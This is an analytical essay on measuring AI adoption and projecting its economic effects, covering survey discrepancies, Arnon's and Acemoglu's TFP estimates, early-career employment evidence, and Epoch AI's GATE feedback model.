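AI use has already appeared to reach a ceiling once when it hadn't. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo Global Management that showed AI use at companies with 250 or more employees peaking at about 14% and slipping to 12%. Under the broader question, use at these companies then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. The new wording explains much of the jump from 12% to 30%, but not the later rise to 40%.

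A modeller therefore has to get the ceiling from somewhere else. Arnon, for example, assumes that 23% of exposed tasks will eventually be worth automating, based on research into which automation is profitable. The ceiling may also move, because a firm with no use for the AI systems of 2026 may well have a use for those of 2030. A logistic curve with a constant $K$ leaves this out.

Firms' own plans are a decent guide to AI use over the next few months, but nobody asks firms about their plans for 2035. In the winter of 2025–26, their answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and 22% were using it in July. In late April 2026, they expected 23% within six months, and the actual share was a point or two higher.

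### What surveys count as adoption

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), gives two figures for AI adoption at the end of 2025, 18% and 78%. The 18% is the Census figure for the share of firms that use AI. It counts every firm equally, and about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. The 78% comes from the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, which weights each firm by its number of employees. It estimates the share of the labour force that works at firms that use AI, including workers who don't use it themselves.

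Allen attributes most of the gap to differences in which firms each survey samples and how it weights them. The Census data suggest that weighting plays a smaller role. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by employment too, which raises the share from 18% to 32% but still leaves a gap of 46 points. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions. The Atlanta Fed showed executives seven kinds of technology, including robotics and data processing with machine learning, while the Census Bureau asked about the last two weeks. Who answers may also matter, since the same paper puts the response rate to the Census questions at around 10%.

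In a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 45% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content, for their job in the second quarter of 2026. Including personal use, the figure was 62% in May, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. The lab adds that only a quarter of users use these tools every day, and that survey results differ on the trend at work, with one showing a decline.

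None of this gives the share of tasks for which people use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) came closest in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, by showing each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation. The workers ticked the tasks they did regularly, then those for which they used generative AI. For two out of five tasks, more than 20% of the people doing the task used AI for it, and the share did not exceed 70% for any task.

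| Quantity | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI for work or personal life | May 2026 | 62% | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Second quarter of 2026 | 45% | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who use it for their job daily | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | Early October 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
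| Employment in firms that use AI (Census) | Winter 2025–26 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Employment in firms that use AI (Atlanta Fed) | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Tasks with more than 20% of workers using AI | August 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% | Bick and colleagues |

The Bass model describes the share of people who have ever adopted a technology. That share can only rise, but current use falls when more people stop than start. A modeller who fits Bass's formula to the Census series assumes that firms never stop using AI.

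### When the question changes

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%. The new wording raised the reported share by about seven points in a few weeks, which would have taken nearly two years at the old series' latest pace of four points a year.

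No single multiplier converts one series into the other. Allen finds that the new question raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A factory that used AI only to write its advertising could correctly have answered no to the old question, which may be why reported use rose so much in manufacturing. A modeller can fit a curve to either series, but fitting one curve to both would count the change in wording as growth in AI use.

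The Census Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. The share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but the small drop in yes answers is poor evidence that adoption has stalled.

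### PCs, the internet and the cloud

Arnon compares generative AI with earlier technologies by counting years from each one's first mass-market product, which for generative AI was ChatGPT in November 2022. Workplace use of PCs, the internet and cloud computing followed similar paths. After ten years, 40% to 50% of workers were using each technology, and growth then continued at a much slower rate.

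His comparison used 2024 data, in which generative AI seemed to be spreading only somewhat faster than the earlier technologies. Use at work passed 40% in the last quarter of 2025, so generative AI took about three years to reach a level that took the earlier technologies roughly ten.

Mixing two measures of adoption weakens the comparison. For PCs and the internet, Arnon uses surveys that asked workers whether they used these technologies at work, much as Bick and colleagues ask about AI. For cloud computing, he uses the share of employment in firms that use it. The AI figure matching the cloud measure would be the 32% or the 78% in the table above, and whether AI is far ahead depends on which one is used. Someone who drafts one email a week with a chatbot also counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

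Fast early adoption also doesn't imply a high ceiling. The share of workers using generative AI grew by 3.4 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, 2.7 in the next and 1.8 in the one after. If the increases kept shrinking at that pace, use at work would level off at about 50%. The earlier technologies also slowed after reaching 40% to 50%, but took several years longer to get there. However, three quarters of data are weak evidence, because the same series fell by more than two points in late 2024 and then recovered. Those quarters look rather like Apollo's chart of large companies.

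### How deeply large companies use AI

The slower part of adoption is building AI into the way a company works. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. They had a language model score each company from 1 to 5 based on every paragraph about AI in its annual reports for 2016 to 2025. A score of 4 means the company uses AI in production and expects a financial result from it. A 5 means AI is central to its strategy and embedded across the business.

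In 2025, 11% of the companies scored a 5 and another 10% scored a 4. The two groups together made up 5% in 2022, so deep adoption has grown quickly from a low level. Two-thirds of the companies that scored a 5 are technology companies.

US law prohibits materially misleading statements in these reports, which makes them more trustworthy than press releases. But a company that uses AI and doesn't write about it scores a 1, and some technology companies probably score high because they sell AI. Meta gets a 5 partly for the role of AI in its products. The figure for the other sectors matters more for projecting how AI changes ordinary office work, and Yu and colleagues describe growth in those sectors as slow but accelerating.

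Small businesses show a similar gap between using AI and relying on it. Of 2,473 owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI in 2026, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These owners are a selected group, and in the Census data fewer than a quarter of firms with under 20 employees used AI.

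### Uneven use across countries

Most of these surveys cover the United States, so a global projection needs data from other countries. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divided each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by its share of the world's working-age population. In August 2025 the ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was about 17 times higher in Singapore than in India. This measure understates AI use in countries that prefer other chatbots, but the ratios rise with income, which fits the pattern of earlier technologies.

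When AI spreads unevenly between countries, world adoption can appear to reach a ceiling too early. For example, adoption in two groups of countries with equal populations might follow the same logistic curve, with a ceiling of 80% and $r$ at 0.6, but reach its midpoint in 2028 in one group and 2038 in the other. World adoption would be growing by 6 percentage points a year in 2028, 2 in 2033 and 6 again in 2038. A modeller who fitted a single logistic curve to the world data in 2033, when adoption would be 40%, would probably conclude that it had almost levelled off, at half the true ceiling.

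### Will AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Appel and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI, argue that it already has. They point out that AI runs on devices and networks people already have, and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Farm households got electricity over 30 years after cities did, and PCs took about 20 years from 1981 to reach most American homes. An office worker with a browser can start using a chatbot right away. People who tried an early version and gave up also have a reason to come back when AI systems improve.

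Use may also spread from task to task. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply generative AI to more tasks, and that people whose main tasks suit AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that people make the effort to learn AI for one obvious purpose and don't have to repeat it for other tasks. If so, the low shares within each task will rise even if few new people start using AI.

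The case against is that firms are slow to hand work over to AI. Doing so takes checking and reorganizing, and Yu and colleagues also point to retraining and the value of caution while the risks are unclear. They cite theoretical work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which firms hold back until enough time has passed without a disaster, then adopt faster. If that is right, slow adoption today doesn't mean adoption will stay low, and it could later rise steeply.

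Evidence on current use supports the sceptics who doubt the depth of adoption. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Firm Data on AI* that more than two-thirds of executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia use AI regularly, but that executives' use averages only 1.5 hours a week. Among US firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and Tran reports that about half appeared not to use it for any specified task. Technical suitability is also a weak guide to who adopts AI. In the data of Bick and colleagues, different measures of exposure to AI explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure suggests, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules.

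For a while, AI use grew more slowly at smaller firms. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant growth among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026. By October, average use in the smallest firms had risen to 23%, from less than 20% in May.

There is strong evidence that individuals have started using chatbots at work at record speed, but much weaker evidence that companies are rebuilding their operations around AI as quickly. A projection of deep integration by companies therefore shouldn't use the growth rate for individual use. Starting levels differ too, since 45% of workers use generative AI but only 11% of large companies have deeply integrated AI. Using the worker figure for large companies would make the starting point about four times too high, whatever ceiling the projection assumes.

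## From use to output and jobs

45% of American workers use generative AI for their job, but how much more they produce also depends on how much of the work AI can do and how much it saves. Arnon puts a number on each of these factors in a projection for the United States, published in September 2025 by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The projection is short enough to redo by hand, so its assumptions are easy to test.

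### Five numbers multiplied together

The effect of AI on TFP is the product of five factors:

$$\text{gain in TFP} = E \times w \times s \times \lambda \times a$$

- $E$ is exposure, measured as the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do. Arnon estimates 40%.
- $w$ is the share of exposed tasks worth automating, 23%.
- $s$ is the saving in labour costs when a firm uses AI for a task. It starts at 25% and rises to 40% over the coming decades.
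- $\lambda$ is labour's share of the income from those tasks. The formula needs it because AI saves staff time but not office rent. Arnon doesn't state his value, so 60% is an assumption.
- $a$ is adoption, the share of the worthwhile tasks for which firms already use AI.

With today's values and full adoption, AI affects 40% × 23% = 9.2% of GDP, and the gain is 9.2% × 25% × 60%, or about 1.4%. Arnon expects the 9.2% to reach around 15% within two decades, because exposed industries grow faster than the rest and more tasks become worth automating. With 15% and savings of 40%, the gain is 3.6%, close to his own figure of 3.7% for 2075. This doesn't confirm the 60%, because part of his figure comes from shifts between industries that the formula leaves out.

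Arnon took this approach, apart from the adoption factor, from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first circulated in 2024. The approach relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a task makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2% more with the same resources. This estimate works well for small changes in cost, but a large change would alter how much people spend on the task, and so its share of the economy.

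The 40% comes from ratings of individual tasks, which Arnon averages by occupation and weights by wages. He estimates that AI could do about 76% of the work in office and administrative support, 63% in computing and mathematics, 9% in construction and 3% in cleaning and grounds maintenance. The share generally rises with pay until about the 80th percentile of earnings, where it is around half. It is lower among the highest earners, such as executives, athletes and medical specialists.

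### Growth fades but the gain stays

| Year | Added to TFP growth that year (percentage points) | TFP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01 | +0.01% |
| 2027 | 0.09 | +0.15% |
| 2030 | 0.18 | +0.6% |
| 2032 | 0.20 | +1.0% |
| 2035 | 0.17 | +1.5% |
| 2040 | 0.09 | +2.2% |
| 2050 | 0.04 | +2.7% |
| 2055 | 0.04 | +2.9% |
| 2075 | Just under 0.04 | +3.7% |

Arnon gives the levels for 2035, 2055 and 2075, and the other levels are sums of his yearly figures. The middle column peaks in 2032 and then declines, while the last column never falls.

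In any model where adoption follows an S-curve, AI's contribution to yearly growth rises and then falls. Suppose full adoption would raise output by 2%, and adoption goes from zero to 10%, 30%, 60%, 80% and 90% over five years. Output is then 0.2%, 0.6%, 1.2%, 1.6% and 1.8% higher than without AI, so the yearly additions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 points. A firm that starts saving time with AI in 2032 still saves it in 2050, but the saving adds to growth only in 2032.

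Growth settles slightly above its old rate. The industries most exposed to AI already had faster productivity growth, and AI makes them a larger part of the economy. Arnon puts this lasting effect at just under 0.04 points a year, which accounts for most of the 1.2 points that TFP gains between 2045 and 2075.

If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a gain of 2.7% by 2050 means it reaches the size it would have had in 2050 about 16 months early. Arnon calls the effect "material but not transformative".

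Individual use of generative AI has spread faster than the earlier technologies he based his adoption curve on. Shifting the whole curve five years earlier raises the gain in 2030 from 0.6% to 1.5%, but the gain in 2055 only from 2.9% to 3.1%. An error in the speed of adoption therefore matters most in the early years, while an error in exposure or savings changes the gain in every year by the same proportion.

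### Why Acemoglu gets a smaller number

Acemoglu uses the same framework but puts exposure at 20% instead of 40%. Both economists start from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five categories, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, by how much of each task AI could complete at high quality.

The disagreement is mostly about the middle category, which has a score of 0.5 and covers tasks where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read the score to mean that AI could do 50% of the work. Acemoglu counts only tasks where AI could do more than half, so this reading excludes the whole category.

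| Share of the work AI could do | Share of US jobs | Acemoglu's weight | Arnon's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 90% | 15% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 90% to 99% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1% | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the job shares by the weights gives exposure of 20% with Acemoglu's weights and 36% with Arnon's. (Weighting by wages as well raises Arnon's figure to 40%.) Of the 16-point difference, 11 points come from the different weights for the middle category and five from those for the 90% to 99% category.

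Arnon's reading is better because it follows the original definition of the categories. He also used the scores directly as weights, with no category left out, and got 38%. Including tasks where AI could do less than half the work, at a weight of 0.25, raises exposure to 48% and the gain by 2075 to 4.4%.

But exposure explains less than half of the gap between the two results. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, assuming full adoption and keeping labour's share at the assumed 60%.

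| Change | GDP affected | Labour cost savings | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's exposure of 20% | 4.6% | 25% | 0.7% |
| Arnon's exposure of 40% | 9.2% | 25% | 1.4% |
| More of GDP affected over time | 15% | 25% | 2.3% |
| Larger savings over time | 15% | 40% | 3.6% |

Correcting the exposure estimate doubles the gain. Arnon's assumptions about future improvement then multiply it by another 2.6, and rereading the definitions can't show whether those assumptions are right.

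### Weak points in the inputs

The 25% saving is a rough average of seven studies that measured different things. Customer service staff with an AI assistant completed 14% more tasks, and software developers with a coding assistant completed 26% more. A developer who completes 26% more tasks in the same time spends 21% less time on each, so the 26% figure slightly overstates the saving. Two of the other studies are about hiring, and one of them found that job seekers who used software to improve their résumés were 8% more likely to get hired, which isn't a labour saving.

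The gains in the seven studies range from around 10% to 55%. With the other inputs held at today's values, that range implies a TFP gain of about 0.6% to 3%.

Arnon and Acemoglu both take the 23% from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision (software that interprets images). The share of exposed tasks worth automating could well be higher for generative AI, because a chatbot doesn't need the cameras and custom software that an automatic inspection system needs at each site. Doubling that share would double every figure in the projection.

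The formula also has no place for the task horizon. In Arnon's projection, better AI systems save more labour on exposed tasks and make more of those tasks worth automating, but they don't make new kinds of task exposed. Exposure rises only because exposed industries grow. If AI systems in 2040 can manage a construction site or, with a robot body, clean a building, the projection misses it. (It covers only generative AI in any case.)

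Arnon names three further omissions: new products and kinds of work that AI makes possible, changes in quality, and AI's effect on innovation. Quality could rise or fall, since a firm may use AI to produce something cheaper and worse. He says the effect on innovation could also be positive or negative.

Innovation is probably the most important of these for a 25-year projection, because it could change the growth rate for as long as it lasts. If AI-assisted research added 0.1 percentage points to TFP growth every year from 2025, TFP would be 2.5% higher by 2050, nearly as large as the whole gain Arnon projects for that year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole macroeconomic impact but leaves out the most important channels. This criticism of his scope is fair, but it doesn't include an estimate of the missing channels' effect. Models in which AI speeds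 up its own development are attempts to estimate it, and their results are far larger.

### From saved labour to jobs

Arnon's formula only estimates output, but his inputs also imply how much labour AI saves. If firms use AI for 15% of the economy's work and save 40% of the labour cost of that work, they save 6% of all wages. That could mean 6% fewer jobs, or no loss of jobs if people find other work.

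Which of these happens depends largely on demand. Suppose AI lets translators produce 25% more per hour, and prices fall as a result. If customers then buy 10% more translation, the work takes 12% fewer hours. If they buy 40% more, it takes 12% more hours.

A yearly projection of jobs keeps separate accounts for displacement, meaning the jobs that disappear as AI takes over work, and for the creation of new jobs:

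$$J_{t+1} = J_t - D_t + C_t$$

$J$ is the number of jobs, $D$ is displacement and $C$ is creation. In a country with 100 million jobs, if the 6% is spread evenly over 25 years, displacement is 240,000 jobs a year. The change in $J$ depends on how many new jobs appear for every 100 lost.

| New jobs per 100 lost | Change after 1 year | Change after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −120,000 | −3 million |
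| 90 | −24,000 | −600,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | +24,000 | +600,000 |

After one year, even the worst case is a loss of about 0.1% of all jobs, which ordinary economic ups and downs would hide. So the modeller has to choose the rate of job creation long before employment data can show whether it was right, and that choice determines whether the projection shows AI adding or removing jobs.

Reallocation, the movement of people from lost jobs to new ones, needs its own equation because it takes time. If a share $m$ of the people displaced by AI find new work each year, the number still without work is

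$$U_{t+1} = (1-m)(U_t + D_t)$$

Even if the economy creates a new job for every one lost, displaced workers may take time to find work. If half of them find a new job within a year, the number without work levels off at 240,000. If only a quarter do, it reaches about 550,000 after five years and levels off at 720,000. A 10% shortfall in job creation would leave the economy only 120,000 jobs short after five years, but that gap would keep growing for as long as the shortfall lasted. After 25 years, it would be almost as large as the number without work in the slower rehiring case.

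### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of displacement so far comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The sample shows no sign of economy-wide displacement, though it includes only firms that survived the whole period, which tends to make growth look better.

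Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before, so a modeller who counts layoffs would miss the gap.

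The effect on the whole economy is still small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire gap and none of the missing workers found jobs elsewhere, the gap would equal at most 1.2% of employment in the sample over three and a half years.

It is less clear whether AI caused this, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to show that it did. Employment of young workers grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation with a college degree halves that gap to 9 points, which is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Education could be a rival explanation, or AI could be affecting educated workers more because it mostly replaces knowledge learned from textbooks. Employment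 in more and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic's data on Claude distinguish uses in which AI does the work from uses in which it helps a person do it. Among young workers, employment fell more in occupations where AI commonly does the work. Among workers over 40, employment is slightly higher in occupations where AI commonly helps a person. We wouldn't expect this pattern if the cause were interest rates or remote work.

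### Why unemployment figures show less

If firms are hiring fewer graduates, more graduates should be looking for work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked for such an increase in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. Using the same months matters because unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

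They found no spike in 2026, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. They then added graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. Including this group made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but the broader rate still didn't increase significantly in 2026.

Both results can be true. The payroll study counts people in certain occupations, whereas the unemployment rate counts people without any job, so a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop lowers the first figure without raising the second. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), which rates college majors by how exposed their graduates' usual occupations are to AI, offers some support for this. It estimates that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed graduates,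 and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. If those majors made up a fifth of all graduates, this would lower overall graduate employment by one point, which a survey could easily miss.

The choice of comparison group may also hide an effect. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, and concludes that AI probably isn't responsible. But *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that employment in exposed occupations fell mainly among young workers without degrees. If AI affects both groups, comparing one with the other will understate its effect. Fairlie and Wu's comparison with older graduates avoids this problem and shows no significant rise either.

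Remote work is the main rival explanation. Managers find it harder to train new staff remotely, so firms may prefer experienced people. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in 2017–2019 and 3.7% in 2022–2025, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of that rise to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. Fairlie and Wu also find some link between unemployment in 2026 and how easily an occupation can be done remotely. In the payroll data, however, accounting for remote work narrows the 18-point gap only to 15 points. Remote work probably explains part of young graduates' trouble since the pandemic, but not most of the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations.

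### Evidence on job creation and reallocation

One of the main studies outside the United States is by Humlum and Vestergaard, who surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that they found higher productivity but no significant effect on earnings or hours. These findings are hard to reconcile with large displacement of workers. But the study dates from 2025, before much of the recent growth in AI use, and an average over all workers in an occupation can hide a fall in entry-level hiring.

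In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Humlum also cites evidence that AI creates jobs, from a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs. At the firms that spent most on AI, entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. But firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that comparisons between adopters and other firms have this weakness. Some of the growth may also have come at the expense of competitors, in which case the economy gained fewer jobs than the 12% suggests.

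The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research finding that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT came out, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. A translator can't become a machine learning programmer in a few weeks, so some people would have been left without work even if there had been as many new jobs as lost ones.

Reallocation among employees has not visibly sped up. A study by the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, which Money covered in 2025, found that the US occupational mix changed no faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than during earlier waves of technology, and that the change began before generative AI arrived. In the ADP data, the decline in exposed occupations reduced total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 points, and growth in other occupations offset about 4 of those points.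 Payroll records don't show whether workers moved from the exposed occupations to the growing ones, so a modeller can't calculate a reallocation rate from those two numbers.

None of these studies measures the rate of job creation that a projection to 2050 needs, but the payroll evidence does suggest that the equations should track workers by age. Suppose each new group of young workers in exposed occupations stays 19% smaller than it would have been, and nobody enters those occupations later in life. With careers from 22 to 65 and age groups of equal size, total employment in those occupations would already be just under 2% lower. By 2050 the shortfall would cover everyone up to the age of 49 and reach about 12%, even if nobody was laid off and the gap among young workers never widened. If firms instead hired the missing people at 30, most of the shortfall would disappear. The first graduates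 to start work after ChatGPT are still in their twenties, so it is too early to tell whether firms will do this.

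## Models in which AI's effects feed back into its development

In feedback models, AI can speed up its own development. It raises output, which leaves more money to spend on AI, and better AI systems can do some of the research that produces their successors. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, models the feedback through spending, while the AI Futures Project's model covers research. Arnon's Penn Wharton projection, by contrast, fixes adoption and savings in advance, so a boom in output would not make AI improve any faster.

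### One cycle of GATE

Epoch AI starts the model in 2025, with world output at $110 trillion a year and spending on AI hardware at $200 billion. Investment can go to more chips, research on better chips or research on better algorithms. All three raise *effective compute*, computing power adjusted upward for more efficient algorithms. A better algorithm gets more out of every chip already in use, without the new purchases that a better chip design requires.

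Chip production is hard to expand quickly, so the model includes adjustment costs, which make each chip more expensive the faster the stock grows. With the default settings, adding 10% to the world's AI chips within a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price per chip, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs ten times. About 30% of the stock is also lost every year.

Research has diminishing returns too. If $S$ is software efficiency and $I$ is yearly spending on software research, efficiency grows at the rate

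$$g_S=\theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.14 and $\phi$ at 0.32, doubling the spending raises the growth rate by only 10%, and each doubling of efficiency lowers it by 20% because the easy improvements have gone. (The constant $\theta$ matches the formula to a starting growth rate of 70% a year.)

Effective compute then determines the share of all tasks that AI can do. The share is 10% at the start and reaches 100% once training has used $10^{36.5}$ arithmetic operations, a figure from a 2020 estimate based on the human brain and evolution. Epoch AI allows values from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$. The share stays at 10% until training passes a threshold, after which every tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points. When the model starts, the largest training run has used about $5\times10^{25}$ operations. Even with an allowance for AI systems that do better when they run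 longer, training has to grow about 230-fold to reach the threshold.

The model uses the computing power left over from training to run "digital workers". Each worker needs more computing power for harder tasks. The model starts with $10^{28}$ operations a year, which would be enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

Human and digital workers, together with buildings and machines, produce the world's output, and some of that output goes back into AI. Suppose output rises by 20%, or $22 trillion, and a fifth of the increase goes to AI (both shares are invented). AI would then receive an extra $4.4 trillion, which is 22 times what the world spent on AI hardware at the start. A modest gain in output can multiply AI's budget because AI is such a small part of all spending.

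### A planner with perfect foresight

In GATE, a single imaginary planner, rather than competing companies, decides how much the world consumes and invests. The planner aims for the highest total well-being over time, with later years counting for less. By default it has perfect foresight, so it knows that AI will eventually do every task and how much compute that will take. A computer finds the best plan by adjusting the choices for all years at once, over a period about twice as long as the one displayed.

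In the model's default run, the planner puts about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, into AI in 2025, although AI produces little at first. Epoch AI explains that full automation could capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year, so reaching it sooner is worth a great deal.

The actual hardware spending that Epoch AI used as its starting point was less than a hundredth of this amount. Epoch AI considers several explanations for the gap, including regulation, the cost of robots and AI companies' inability to capture all the benefits of their research, but can't say which matters most. It also says that investors may be able to see mistakes in GATE. It still takes the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That evidence looks weak to me, because a planner certain of full automation would find almost any budget too small.

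An optional module removes that certainty. The user lists possible limits on the share of tasks AI can ever do and gives each a probability, and the planner drops a limit once AI passes it. In an example from Epoch AI, investors start with a 50% chance that AI can do at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that the limit is 80% and a 20% chance that there is no limit. Once AI passes half, the example splits the rejected 50% evenly between the other two possibilities, giving 55% for the 80% limit and 45% for no limit. The paper's formula instead keeps the remaining probabilities in proportion, giving 60% and 40%.

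The true limit in the simulation is always the highest one on the list, whatever the planner believes. The module therefore shows how doubt slows investment, but it doesn't produce a range of outcomes in which AI sometimes stalls. A user who wants to see what happens if AI stalls at 50% automation has to leave full automation off the list.

### The 23% figure

In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025), two economists report that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in GATE's default run. Epoch AI gives the same figure in a June 2025 post and considers it extremely unlikely to come true. The hosts sometimes misstate it as 27%. Both put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand, and one pointed out that the easiest way to reach it would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026, so that growth in 2027 started from a low base.

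In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. Epoch AI describes the acceleration as taking roughly a decade, with growth at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year.

GATE's projections already compare poorly with real events. Its path to 2027 relies on the $25 trillion of investment in 2025, which didn't happen. Growth of 23% would also mean adding at least $25 trillion to world output in a single year. GATE assumes no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and firms using it for that task, but only about a quarter of US firms reported any use of AI in October 2026. Someone could start the model later and leave the rest unchanged, but the missed investment is also a reason to doubt how the planner makes decisions, which a later start wouldn't fix.

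Epoch AI tried to slow economic growth in the model with three add-ons. The first is the uncertainty module, which sets a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. The second lowers the returns to research, because AI companies don't capture all the benefits. The third stops workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% around full automation. The first two together only reduce AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%.

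### What GATE leaves out

Some of GATE's omissions make growth too fast, because digital workers can replace people at any task without robots or other equipment, and training never runs short of data. Epoch AI also holds total factor productivity constant, which makes growth too slow because AI doesn't help invent better medicines or materials. The model has no new kinds of work for people to move into, and no wages, prices or interest rates that economists could compare with real markets.

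The computer can also fail to find the best plan for some settings. Epoch AI advises users who get an odd result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. That is a sensible test of the calculation, but it can't reveal an error in the equations.

Ben Golub, an economist who wrote one of the two reviews, liked the model's treatment of hardware and software and recommended publication. In comments published by Epoch AI, he said his main concern was that GATE uses one constant for how well AI and human work complement each other. An AI system that does routine work may at first make an experienced lawyer more valuable, then become good enough to replace the lawyer. Golub thought that letting this relationship change could alter many of the model's results.

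He also questioned whether larger AI systems do complex tasks more cheaply, since companies generally charge the most to run their largest models. He doubted that the world necessarily does too little AI research, because companies may ignore its dangers as well as some of its benefits to others.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE's projections were far too slow. In his review, also published by Epoch AI, he wrote that the model seems to ignore AI systems that are much faster or better than people, and that he couldn't see how it accounts for AI speeding up research. Even the website's run with 95th-percentile settings was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, but the paper supports his point about research. In GATE, spending drives progress in hardware and software, and the AI systems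 themselves never become better researchers.

Epoch AI treats criticism from both directions as a reason to take its model's results seriously. But errors in opposite directions may not cancel, and nobody has measured either one. Epoch AI's 2025 impact report still lists calibrating the model with real-world data as future work.

### Tasks that hold back the total

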